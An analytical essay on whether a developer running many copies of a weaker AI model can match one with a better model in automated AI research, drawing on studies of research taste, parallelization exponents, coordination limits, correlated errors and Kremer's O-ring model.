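A model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has a taste score of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.84. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

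If the trend carries over to real AI research, a developer whose model is three months ahead gets about twice as much from each hour of experiments. This is the best evidence so far that a better model can partly make up for having less computing power.

The measure is based on hours on one chip, with experiments run one at a time. A taste of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware, which Jaffe and Sherburn stress is different from needing half the hardware. More chips let a developer run more experiments in each round but don't add rounds in which to learn from the results. B therefore cannot assume that twice as many chips would offset a taste of 2.

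The final results improved much more slowly than the chip hours suggest. Models' scores at the end of the 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Models have mainly become quicker at reaching results that an expert could also reach.

The problems were also unusually convenient, because participants had a clear goal and could score each attempt quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the taste of two models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and the human experts didn't invent anything new either. But the strongest humans first measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1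 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, using parameters chosen by Kokotajlo, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. This result assumes that skill at choosing problems, which they did not test, improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. They describe the exercise as a naive extrapolation.

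### Open-ended research

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for chips. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

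The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one bug in the software that ran the agents. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors started with, but dropped them after small and weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had more than 100 hours left. Other AI models reviewed the work and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again.

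Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more computing power would probably not have prevented the failures in these papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The result may already be out of date, since Opus 5.5 scored 2.7 times as high as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal.

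The two studies may both be right, because they measure different parts of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and the score, while Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide which evidence would settle an open question. How much A gains from a better model depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. If most progress comes from improving a known measure, current models already have useful taste, but if it depends on new research directions, even the best copies may still need people to choose them.

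*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested a step between these two, in which agents propose small experiments based on a recent paper. Six models each read seven papers, proposed five experiments per paper and ranked them by promise. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged the results. The agents' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but there was no evidence that they did better than the first experiment each agent wrote down.

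The quality of the proposals differed more clearly between models. About three in five experiments from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. Experiments from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were sound as often as those from GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38 percent were informative, compared with 74 percent of Sol's. Working alone, Luna was also worse value, producing 8 good experiments per $100 compared with Sol's 30. Working as a team, Luna almost caught up, at 25 compared with 28. These figures are rough because they cover only seven papers and AI models did the judging, but they suggest that a weaker model can waste experiment compute on tests that run correctly but are uninformative.

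The larger models also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, all eight of their attempts began with the same experiment. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports a similar pattern across eight models, which differed from the papers' authors in some of the same ways when choosing what to study next.

Asking for more proposals does not seem to solve this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares sets of proposals by models with the papers that a research community wrote. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but much less often took the same approaches. Even with sets up to 17 times larger, the resemblance levelled off well below the human level. Resemblance to human work is an imperfect standard, since an idea that no human had may still be good. But the result is a bad sign for B if B depends on enough copies of a weaker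 model eventually thinking of everything a research community would.

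## Why more copies add less than their number

Developer B may run ten or thirty times as many copies as A, but its research won't go ten or thirty times as fast. Copies repeat each other's work, wait for results, spend time keeping each other informed and make the same mistakes. Economists usually sum up such losses in one number, the parallelization exponent λ (lambda):

pace of progress = constant × (number of copies)^λ

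If λ were 1, twice as many copies would double the pace. The lower it is, the less each extra copy adds.

| λ | Pace with 10 times the copies | Pace with 100 times the copies | Copies needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 25 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |

The formula comes from a standard model of economic growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the model to AI research and writes it as

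growth in technology = δ × (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Both λ and β slow progress, but λ describes the effect of many copies working at the same time, while β would make next year's improvements take more work than this year's even for a lone researcher.

Estimates of λ for AI copies are mostly assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 for technological research across the whole economy. It also raises the possibility that λ falls as the number of AI researchers grows, because they would start with the tasks that are easiest to share out. A single exponent may therefore overstate how much a developer gains from running a very large number of copies.

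### Repeated work and dependent steps

If 100 copies each independently pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will test only about 63 of the ideas on average, because many copies will pick the same ones. Real copies would probably cover fewer, since they tend to favour the same ideas, as the larger models did in rTaste.

A shared list of claimed ideas would prevent most duplicate work. Each added copy would still contribute less than the one before, because some ideas are more promising than others and sensible copies will take the best ones first. The hundredth copy would then work on the hundredth-best idea.

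Other work can't start until something else is finished. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how much this matters. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ S)

Here f is the share of the work that can go faster, and S is how many times as fast that share goes. If extra copies do 40 days of a 100-day project 90 times as fast, those 40 days shrink to less than half a day. The other 60 days remain, so the whole project goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Unlimited copies would raise the overall speedup to about 1.67.

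Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes the mix of work stays the same. A developer with many copies might reorganise the project, for example by running ten versions of an experiment at once instead of waiting for each result before choosing the next version. This saves time but uses more chips, so B could do it more easily than A.

Some waiting is harder to avoid because each update to a model in a training run starts from the result of the previous one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this the serial depth of experiments. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but finishing a long chain of dependent calculations sooner requires advances such as faster chips.

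### Coordination

Researchers who depend on each other's results have to keep each other informed. A group of 10 researchers contains 45 pairs, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500. Managers and written summaries reduce the number of conversations, but some information gets lost. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) warned that extra workers might "just create more work for each other", for example by having to review each other's code.

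AI copies have some advantages here. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical weights and the same information, and that they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

Copies can't read everything the others write. If 10,000 copies each write one page of results a day, each would have to read 10,000 pages a day to keep up. Some copies will have to decide which results the others need to see, and that takes judgement, which favours a better model.

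### Shared blind spots

Well-organised copies can still all be wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer asks N copies how promising an experiment is and averages their answers. Independent errors mostly cancel out, but if every copy tends to overrate the same kind of experiment, averaging more answers doesn't remove that shared error.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ (rho) between the errors of any two copies. If each copy's error has variance v, the average of N answers has an error variance of v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N. Independent answers would have a variance of v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the copies are worth:

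effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between copies, 10 copies count as about 5 independent opinions, 100 copies as about 9, and 1,000 copies as about 10. The total never exceeds 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. Making the copies less alike helps more than adding copies, since halving the correlation to 0.05 makes 100 copies count as about 17 opinions. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true figure probably varies a lot between questions.

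The formula applies when copies judge the same question. If a thousand copies each work on a different bug, they still fix most of the bugs, even if they all struggle with the same kind. Correlated errors therefore hurt the many weaker copies most when research depends on judgement, and much less in routine engineering.

There is some direct evidence that AI-generated research ideas are too similar. In a 2026 study, researchers used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields. Each time, the agents started from five papers in one research area, and the researchers compared the ideas with human-written papers in that area.

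The AI ideas clustered more tightly than the human papers, and they stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers that built on those papers did. About 90 percent of the ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent addressed a new research question. Agents that could search the literature produced ideas somewhat further from the starting papers, but the more elaborate systems did not substantially narrow the gap with human research.

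The setup may explain part of the clustering, because the human authors had read far more than the same five papers. Four of the five models were also small by current standards. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had ideas in areas where papers are cited about as often as the human follow-up work, but its ideas covered a narrower range. This suggests that a better model can improve the typical idea without making the whole set more varied, so better copies alone would not solve the problem for A.

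Other comparisons support the same conclusion but are further from AI research. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets of ideas from people and from GPT-3 or GPT-4, on subjects such as new businesses and unusual uses for everyday objects. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, by margins ranging from small to very large. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku proposed one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, and even this small set contained repeated ideas.

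Similarity is hard to measure, and some published claims go too far. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that treated pairs of answers above a certain similarity score as evidence of convergence. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded that score, because both answers responded to the same prompt. The pairs in the original study still exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence was real.

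Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. About 80 percent compared time to a river. The 617 answers that offered only one metaphor were less varied than if they had been split evenly between two comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably produced more diverse answers, so developers can reduce the problem with little effort, at least for short creative tasks.

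### A limit on useful copies

In the standard growth model, extra copies always help. Even with a λ of 0.3, a developer could make progress a thousand times as fast by running ten billion times as many copies. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of building and testing.

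A developer also could not skip the rounds by trying every possible AI model at once. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit. It would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all.

Trammell therefore adds another ingredient to the growth model, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. In simplified form:

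effective research effort = the smaller of actual research effort and the effort that current tools can use

Suppose λ is 0.5 and current tools let at most 10,000 copies work together usefully. A has 10,000 copies and B has 100,000 of equal quality. Under the standard model, B progresses 3.2 times as fast as A, but with this limit they progress at the same pace. B would do better to improve its coordination tools or use the extra chips for something else.

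The limit rises as the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit never matters and the standard model holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, automated research can still produce a slower explosion in progress. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

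This is a good argument that the standard formula breaks down at some scale, but it doesn't show where. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, we can learn little about the limit from historical data. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly duplicate work, without confusing that loss with improvements getting harder to find.

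Tadepalli objects to another feature of the standard model. Because it adds up research effort without regard to who supplies it, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and assumes that AI can do only a share α of them, leaving the rest to people. Since a project needs all kinds of tasks, the human ones eventually hold it back:

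maximum research effort = human effort × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, unlimited copies that can do half the tasks increase research effort at most about sixfold. If they can do 90 percent of the tasks, the maximum increase is about 370-fold. Adding copies only brings a developer closer to the maximum, which a better model raises.

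That favours A as long as there is some work B's model cannot do. The advantage would disappear if both AI models could do every task. Tadepalli's model approaches that point but never reaches it, and it also leaves out experiment compute.

### Thirty copies of every employee

Researchers at AI companies expect sharply diminishing returns from a very large increase in labour. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading companies to suppose that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff. Each copy would have the same skills as the person and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the labour. The company would also have enough extra computing power to run the copies without reducing its normal supply for experiments and training.

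| Researcher | Progress without the copies | Time needed with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

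All these answers are much lower than an estimate based on λ alone. With a λ of 0.5, 900 times the labour would speed up progress 30-fold if speed counted the same as number, and speed should count for more. The main reason for the gap was limited experiment compute. The copies could plan and code much faster, but they would still have to wait for experiments to run, and one researcher said the company already had a backlog.

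The researchers disagreed most about how much more the copies could get out of the same chips. Researcher 5 thought eliminating all bugs would speed up experiments by 5 percent, while researchers 3 and 4 guessed a speedup of two to five times. Researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain from running experiments at smaller scales, while researcher 1 expected a gain of 5 percent. Some methods work only in large models, which limits what small experiments can show.

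Forethought found the five interviewees through its interviewers' professional contacts and thinks they probably expect faster AI progress than most researchers do. The interviewees were also guessing about a situation none of them had seen. The interviews are better evidence of what insiders think would hold research back than of how large the speedup would be.

### Greenblatt's slow corporations

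Ryan Greenblatt tried to make large speedups easier to imagine by first asking how much a company would lose with slower staff. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which he wrote with Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured as the number of H100 chips multiplied by the years they run.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
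|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI copies think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so he expects a speedup of at least 10 times, and his best guess is 20 times.

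The argument depends on gains in labour helping about as much as equivalent losses hurt. For the number of researchers, Greenblatt makes the two changes different sizes so that their effects match. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. With a λ of 0.7 for the first change and 0.3 for the second, each is worth a factor of about 3. If λ were only 0.1 beyond 4,000 researchers, having 50 times as many would add less than 50 percent. A limit of the kind Trammell describes could eliminate the gain.

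The comparison is harder to make symmetrical for researcher quality. Greenblatt acknowledges that the best researchers matter more than the median one. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, including those who may supply most of its good ideas. AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the best, but NormalCorp already had some researchers at that level. Losing a few excellent researchers may therefore harm SlowCorp more than gaining many helps AutomatedCorp.

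To restore the symmetry, every SlowCorp researcher would have to be made worse, and every AutomatedCorp researcher better, by the gap between the median researcher and the best. A few of AutomatedCorp's researchers would then be far better than any human. Greenblatt avoided this version because readers would find it harder to imagine. For A and B, this suggests that once a developer has enough copies as good as the best human, improving some of them might be worth more than running additional copies.

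SlowCorp also has 625,000 chips per researcher, and today's methods are designed for far fewer. A company that had always worked this way would have automated more of its experiments and wasted less of its computing power. Part of SlowCorp's difficulty therefore comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp gets no corresponding benefit from a change in the opposite direction. As Greenblatt accepts, people also spend a larger share of a week than of a year getting started.

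Computing power could limit AutomatedCorp too. If it is fixed, extra labour may add little, just as a farmer with a fixed amount of land loses most of the harvest when water runs short but gains little from a hundred times more water than usual. Greenblatt doubts that AI research has reached this point, because the computing power used in it had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and it would be a coincidence if labour stopped helping just now. But the largest training runs grew as well, so the number of experiments near that size may have changed much less. If researchers learn much more from those experiments than from small ones, a shortage of chips could still limit what extra labour adds.

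Greenblatt best defends the symmetry by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and no better at research than our median researcher. They could doubt that a company like NormalCorp would be much faster than theirs, for the same reasons people doubt AutomatedCorp. Without evidence that the gains start to shrink right at the human level, we should give both speedups similar odds. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't help if evidence about experiments or coordination shows that we are near a limit.

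Greenblatt's guess of 20 matches the highest answer in Forethought's interviews, though his scenario has more labour and better researchers. He also assumes that developers have solved the problem of copies thinking too much alike. Because number, speed and quality all change at once in his scenario, we can't infer from his guess how much B would gain from number alone.

### Copying one researcher or hiring many

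Evidence that adding people brings diminishing returns may not apply to copies. Some people who model AI progress argue that if a company could duplicate one of its best researchers instead of hiring, research output would grow nearly in proportion to the number of copies. Hiring draws on a limited pool of talent, so each new employee tends to be worse than the last, while the thousandth copy is as good as the first. The copies could also learn different things after they start work.

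Critics argue that a company of clones would share the same blind spots, and that science often advances through disagreement between people with different backgrounds. Trammell similarly thinks that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. Even so, one of the critics accepted that the first couple of copies would add about their full value.

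Copies may avoid the fall in quality that comes with hiring, which would make their λ higher than the human one, but they may also lose the variety that new people bring, which would make it lower. Cole and Meyer's study of physics departments found little fall in quality when universities hired more people, so the copies' advantage in quality may be small in practice.

Unlike an employer training people, a developer can let one copy spend a week learning a large codebase and then fork it, starting a thousand new copies that all know what it learned. This saves a thousand weeks of preparation. But if the original misunderstood an experiment, every fork will too, so forking makes errors more correlated even as it improves coordination.

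The developer can then give each fork a different direction. *IDE AAAgent* describes a system that searches for research ideas that are both good and different from each other. Quality matters as well as variety, since a direction can be unusual because it is bad. IdeaTaste found that even much larger sets of AI proposals covered a narrower range than human work. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied today.

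Finally, B can run fewer copies at higher speed. Suppose it replaces 100,000 copies with 20,000 that are five times as fast. With a λ of 0.5, having fewer copies cuts the pace by a factor of 2.2, but the extra speed could multiply it by up to 5, for a net gain of up to about 2.2 times. In practice the gain would be smaller, because chips usually generate text less efficiently at high speed. It would also shrink as the copies spent more time waiting for experiments.

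## How many weaker copies equal a better one

If the pace of progress grows as the number of copies to the power λ, a better model is worth some number of extra copies. Suppose research at A goes q times as fast as it would with the same number of B's copies. B catches up when its extra copies also multiply the pace by q:

(B's copies ÷ A's copies)^λ = q

Raising both sides to the power 1 ÷ λ gives the exchange rate between quality and number:

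B's copies ÷ A's copies = q^(1 ÷ λ)

If q is 2 and λ is 0.5, for example, B needs four times as many copies as A. The table shows the formula's results for three estimates of q, all of which Kokotajlo and Lifland based on their survey of eight friends at AI companies.

| Comparison | q | Copies needed if λ = 0.7 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-best staff against a real company's staff | 2.5 | 4 times | 6 times | 21 times |
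| All-best against all-median staff, experiment selection only | 3.25 | 5 times | 11 times | 51 times |
| All-best against all-median staff, all skills | 6.25 | 14 times | 39 times | 450 times |

The last row is the closest to A and B, because a workforce of B's copies has no stars hidden among its ordinary researchers.

Both q and λ are guesses here, and the formula magnifies any error in q because it raises q to a power greater than 1. With a λ of 0.3, lowering q from 6.25 to 4, Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier guess, cuts the number of copies B needs from 450 times A's to about 100 times.

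The right λ depends on whether the extra copies get extra chips for their experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes they don't. In its model, the pace of progress grows as the square root of research labour, and labour grows as the number of copies to the power 0.6. Multiplying the exponents gives 0.3, so 30 times as many copies make progress 2.8 times as fast. Making each copy 30 times as fast instead would make progress 5.5 times as fast, because it avoids the losses from working in parallel. The 0.3 column therefore suits a developer that adds copies but no chips for experiments. B has more copies and more chips, so it would get more from its copies than that column suggests.

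### Estimates for number, speed and quality

Kokotajlo and Lifland also guessed how much a company would gain, first if everyone worked 30 times as fast, then if it had 30 times as many workers, and finally if everyone were as good as its best researcher.

| Change | Effect on the pace | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times the speed | 7 times | not given |
| 30 times the workers | 3 times | 1.5 to 6 times |
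| Everyone as good as the best | 2.5 times | 1.25 to 5 times |

The figure for speed comes from informal polls. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the experiment compute for each hour of work. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and their median answer was 60 percent of their normal rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because research at leading companies needs more compute, then extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. Working 30 times as fast at 22 percent of the progress per hour gives about 7 times the normal rate of progress.

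The estimated gain from adding workers came from brainstorming how they could help. Extra workers could watch experiments and stop them early, look for flaws in each design, spend longer on the results and pursue theory that needs few chips. A threefold gain from 30 times the workers implies a λ of about 0.32, and the interval around that gain implies a λ between 0.12 and 0.53.

At a λ of 0.32, a company gains about as much from having all its staff match its best as from having 17 times as many workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guesses therefore put a real company's gain from perfect hiring a little below its gain from 30 times the staff, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the two. At the same λ, a workforce of best copies is worth as much as a workforce of median copies about 290 times as large.

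Another of Kokotajlo and Lifland's breakdowns, by contrast, estimates a larger speedup from having more AI researchers than from having more capable ones. It estimates that the better research taste from greater numbers speeds up research by 2 to 8 times, and the better taste from greater capability by 1.5 to 5 times. Multiplying all the factors in that breakdown gave a total speedup of 417, which they considered too high. Similarly, when researchers interviewed by Forethought estimated each source of speedup separately, their answers multiplied to about 14, but they estimated the total at about 5. The separate factors probably overlap, so an estimate for quality or number alone may well be too high.

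### What a tenfold gain in effective compute buys

In his Redwood Research essay on effective compute, Ryan Greenblatt considers the trade-off from the developer's perspective. He cites four kinds of evidence for his guess that each tenfold gain in effective compute could raise quality by about 1.2 standard deviations, while also allowing 3 times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold gain |
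|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

Gains on exams ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam. Contest gains were steadier, with each model scoring about one standard deviation above the one before. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step up to o1 was of similar size.

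AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. That looks like 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain, but Greenblatt notes that Go programs in general passed through the human range more slowly. The brain comparison uses the finding that people whose brains are 12 percent larger have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Twenty such steps make a brain ten times larger, which would add 6 standard deviations. No human brain is close to ten times the normal size, and Greenblatt gives this estimate little weight.

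The first two rows are the most relevant because they compare AI models, though a model can do better on exams and contests without getting better at choosing experiments.

Greenblatt's alternative is that each tenfold gain improves a model's rank among human professionals 20-fold. In a field of two million people, this would move someone from 2,700th to 135th, while a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would move them to about 27th. Greenblatt thinks the rank version understates improvement beyond the human range, since a Go program trained with today's resources would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

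Comparing the parts of this trade requires a common unit. The AI Futures Model's estimate that each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.55 makes the quality gain worth a factor of 1.7. With Forethought's exponents, the extra copies contribute a factor of 1.4 and the extra speed a factor of 1.1, for a combined factor of about 2.6. The quality gain alone would then be worth having about six times as many copies, which is twice the increase in copies the developer actually gets. This calculation combines three sets of guesses and is only an illustration, but it fits Greenblatt's expectation that developers would use much of each gain to improve quality.

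### Davidson's chain of small steps

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, measures all software progress in copies. In his model, software doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips. A gain in quality also counts as a doubling if it raises the pace as much as doubling the number of copies would.

In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a reader objected that within months of full automation, the best AI researchers might make advances that no number of humans could make in the same time, so no number of weaker copies would be equivalent. Davidson agreed that this might be true across a large gap in ability. He suggested comparing researchers who differ only slightly in ability and then chaining those comparisons together.

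He gave an example with made-up numbers. Suppose raising researcher quality by one standard deviation speeds up progress as much as tripling the number of researchers, and tripling the number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5, a gain of six standard deviations makes progress about 11 times as fast. In theory, matching that would take 3^6, or 729, times as many researchers.

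Davidson accepts that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions, that quality converts into copies and that more copies keep helping without limit, and hopes that they roughly cancel out. He doesn't claim that 729 average people could replace one genius. This is reasonable for forecasting one developer's progress, because the copies are only a unit of measurement and the developer never has to run them. But B does have to run them, and although the figure of 729 would measure how far behind B is, running 729 times as many copies might not close the gap.

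Forethought's model treats one doubling of training efficiency as worth 2 doublings of copies, based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Of those 2 doublings, half a doubling is actual extra copies, because more efficient training also produces a model that needs less compute to run. A tenfold gain in effective compute therefore counts as a hundredfold gain in copies, and 100^0.3 is about 4. Davidson confirms that his median assumptions imply a pace about 4 times as fast for each tenfold gain.

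He then checked this figure by combining AI 2027's survey with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a worse human expert from a better one. The result was only 2.2. He first got 1.5, but corrected it after another reader pointed out that he had entered 2.5, the figure for a real company, instead of 6.25.

With an exponent of 0.3, a factor of 4 is worth about 100 times as many copies, while a factor of 2.2 is worth only 14 times as many. Davidson concluded that he may have given too much weight to quality. He also saw a reason to distrust the check, because combined with his other assumptions it implied that doubling effective training compute while running the same number of copies would help less than doubling the copies. That seemed wrong to him.

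That implication may have come from the mistaken input. At an exponent of 0.3, doubling the copies multiplies the pace by 1.23. Doubling effective compute multiplies the pace by 1.13 if a tenfold gain multiplies it by 1.5, but by 1.27 if a tenfold gain multiplies it by 2.2. The check could also be too low because Greenblatt assumes the developer spends part of each gain on copies and speed. Davidson left the question open and called it a big source of uncertainty in his model.

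Some readers doubted the whole approach. One thought Davidson should treat efficiency and quality separately instead of combining them in a single number. Another saw no justification for the assumed returns to parallel labour and worried that the mathematics would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that a simple model shows what the guesses imply and lets others substitute their own. Economists have not settled the matter either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists research taste and the difference between quality and quantity in data and compute among the things future models should include.

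Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's conversion gives quality too little weight. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players ever, would not match the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. If new training methods create similar gaps in research ability, adding steps of equal size will underestimate them.

### Chains of steps that must all succeed

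An older model from economics shows when number cannot replace quality at all. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because its O-rings, which sealed joints in the booster rockets, failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to describe work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. In simplified form:

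expected value = full value × reliability of step 1 × reliability of step 2 × …

Reliability here is the chance that a worker gets a step right. Two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one within a chain of steps, but a firm can run the whole chain as many times as it likes.

Suppose A's copies get each step of a research project right 95 percent of the time and B's copies 80 percent. If every step has to succeed, B's copies can make up for their lower reliability by repeating the project, provided they can tell which attempt worked.

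| Steps | A's chance of success | B's chance of success | Attempts B needs to match one of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 percent | 11 percent | 8 |
| 30 | 21 percent | 0.12 percent | 195 |
| 100 | 0.6 percent | 1 in 5 billion | 29 million |

The number of weaker copies that equals a better one grows with the number of steps in the project. For a ten-step project, a developer with ten times as many copies can make the eight attempts needed. For a hundred-step project, A is unlikely to succeed in a single attempt, but about 150 attempts would give it a 60 percent chance of at least one success. B would need 4.5 billion attempts for the same chance, which isn't feasible because every attempt also uses chips for its experiments.

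The result is very different if B can spot a failed step and redo only that one. B then needs 1.25 tries per step on average and A needs 1.05, so a 100-step project takes B about 125 tries and A about 105. B's extra copies easily make up the difference. B's problem is therefore mistakes that go unnoticed. A crash in the code shows up at once, but a misread result may not, and it can send the next 50 steps in the wrong direction.

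Kremer also assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent. Copies of one model often fail at the same step, so repeated attempts would help B less than the table suggests. If B's model cannot do one of the ten steps at all, running the project again won't help.

In Kremer's O-ring model, a good worker adds more among other good workers, so firms hire people of similar skill. If A gives one of its ten steps to a copy with 80 percent reliability, its chance of success falls from 60 to 50 percent. If B gives one of its ten steps to a copy with 95 percent reliability, its chance rises only from 11 to 13 percent. Mixing strong and weak copies in a chain without checks may therefore be a mistake.

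Kremer finds that if workers can catch mistakes between stages, the most skilled should work on the last stages, where an error destroys the most valuable work. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. An AI developer might similarly use cheap copies for small tests and its best ones to check the plan for a large training run.

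Much research is less fragile than this. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes Garett Jones's extension of Kremer's model, which adds a "foolproof" sector of jobs such as cleaning and gardening. Less skilled workers do these jobs less efficiently but don't ruin the result, so a couple of them can replace one skilled worker. Trying 500 combinations of training settings is close to foolproof, since a bad run wastes only the chip time it used. In this kind of work, B's copies can replace A's at a fairly steady rate, and the overall rate depends on how much of AI research resembles it.

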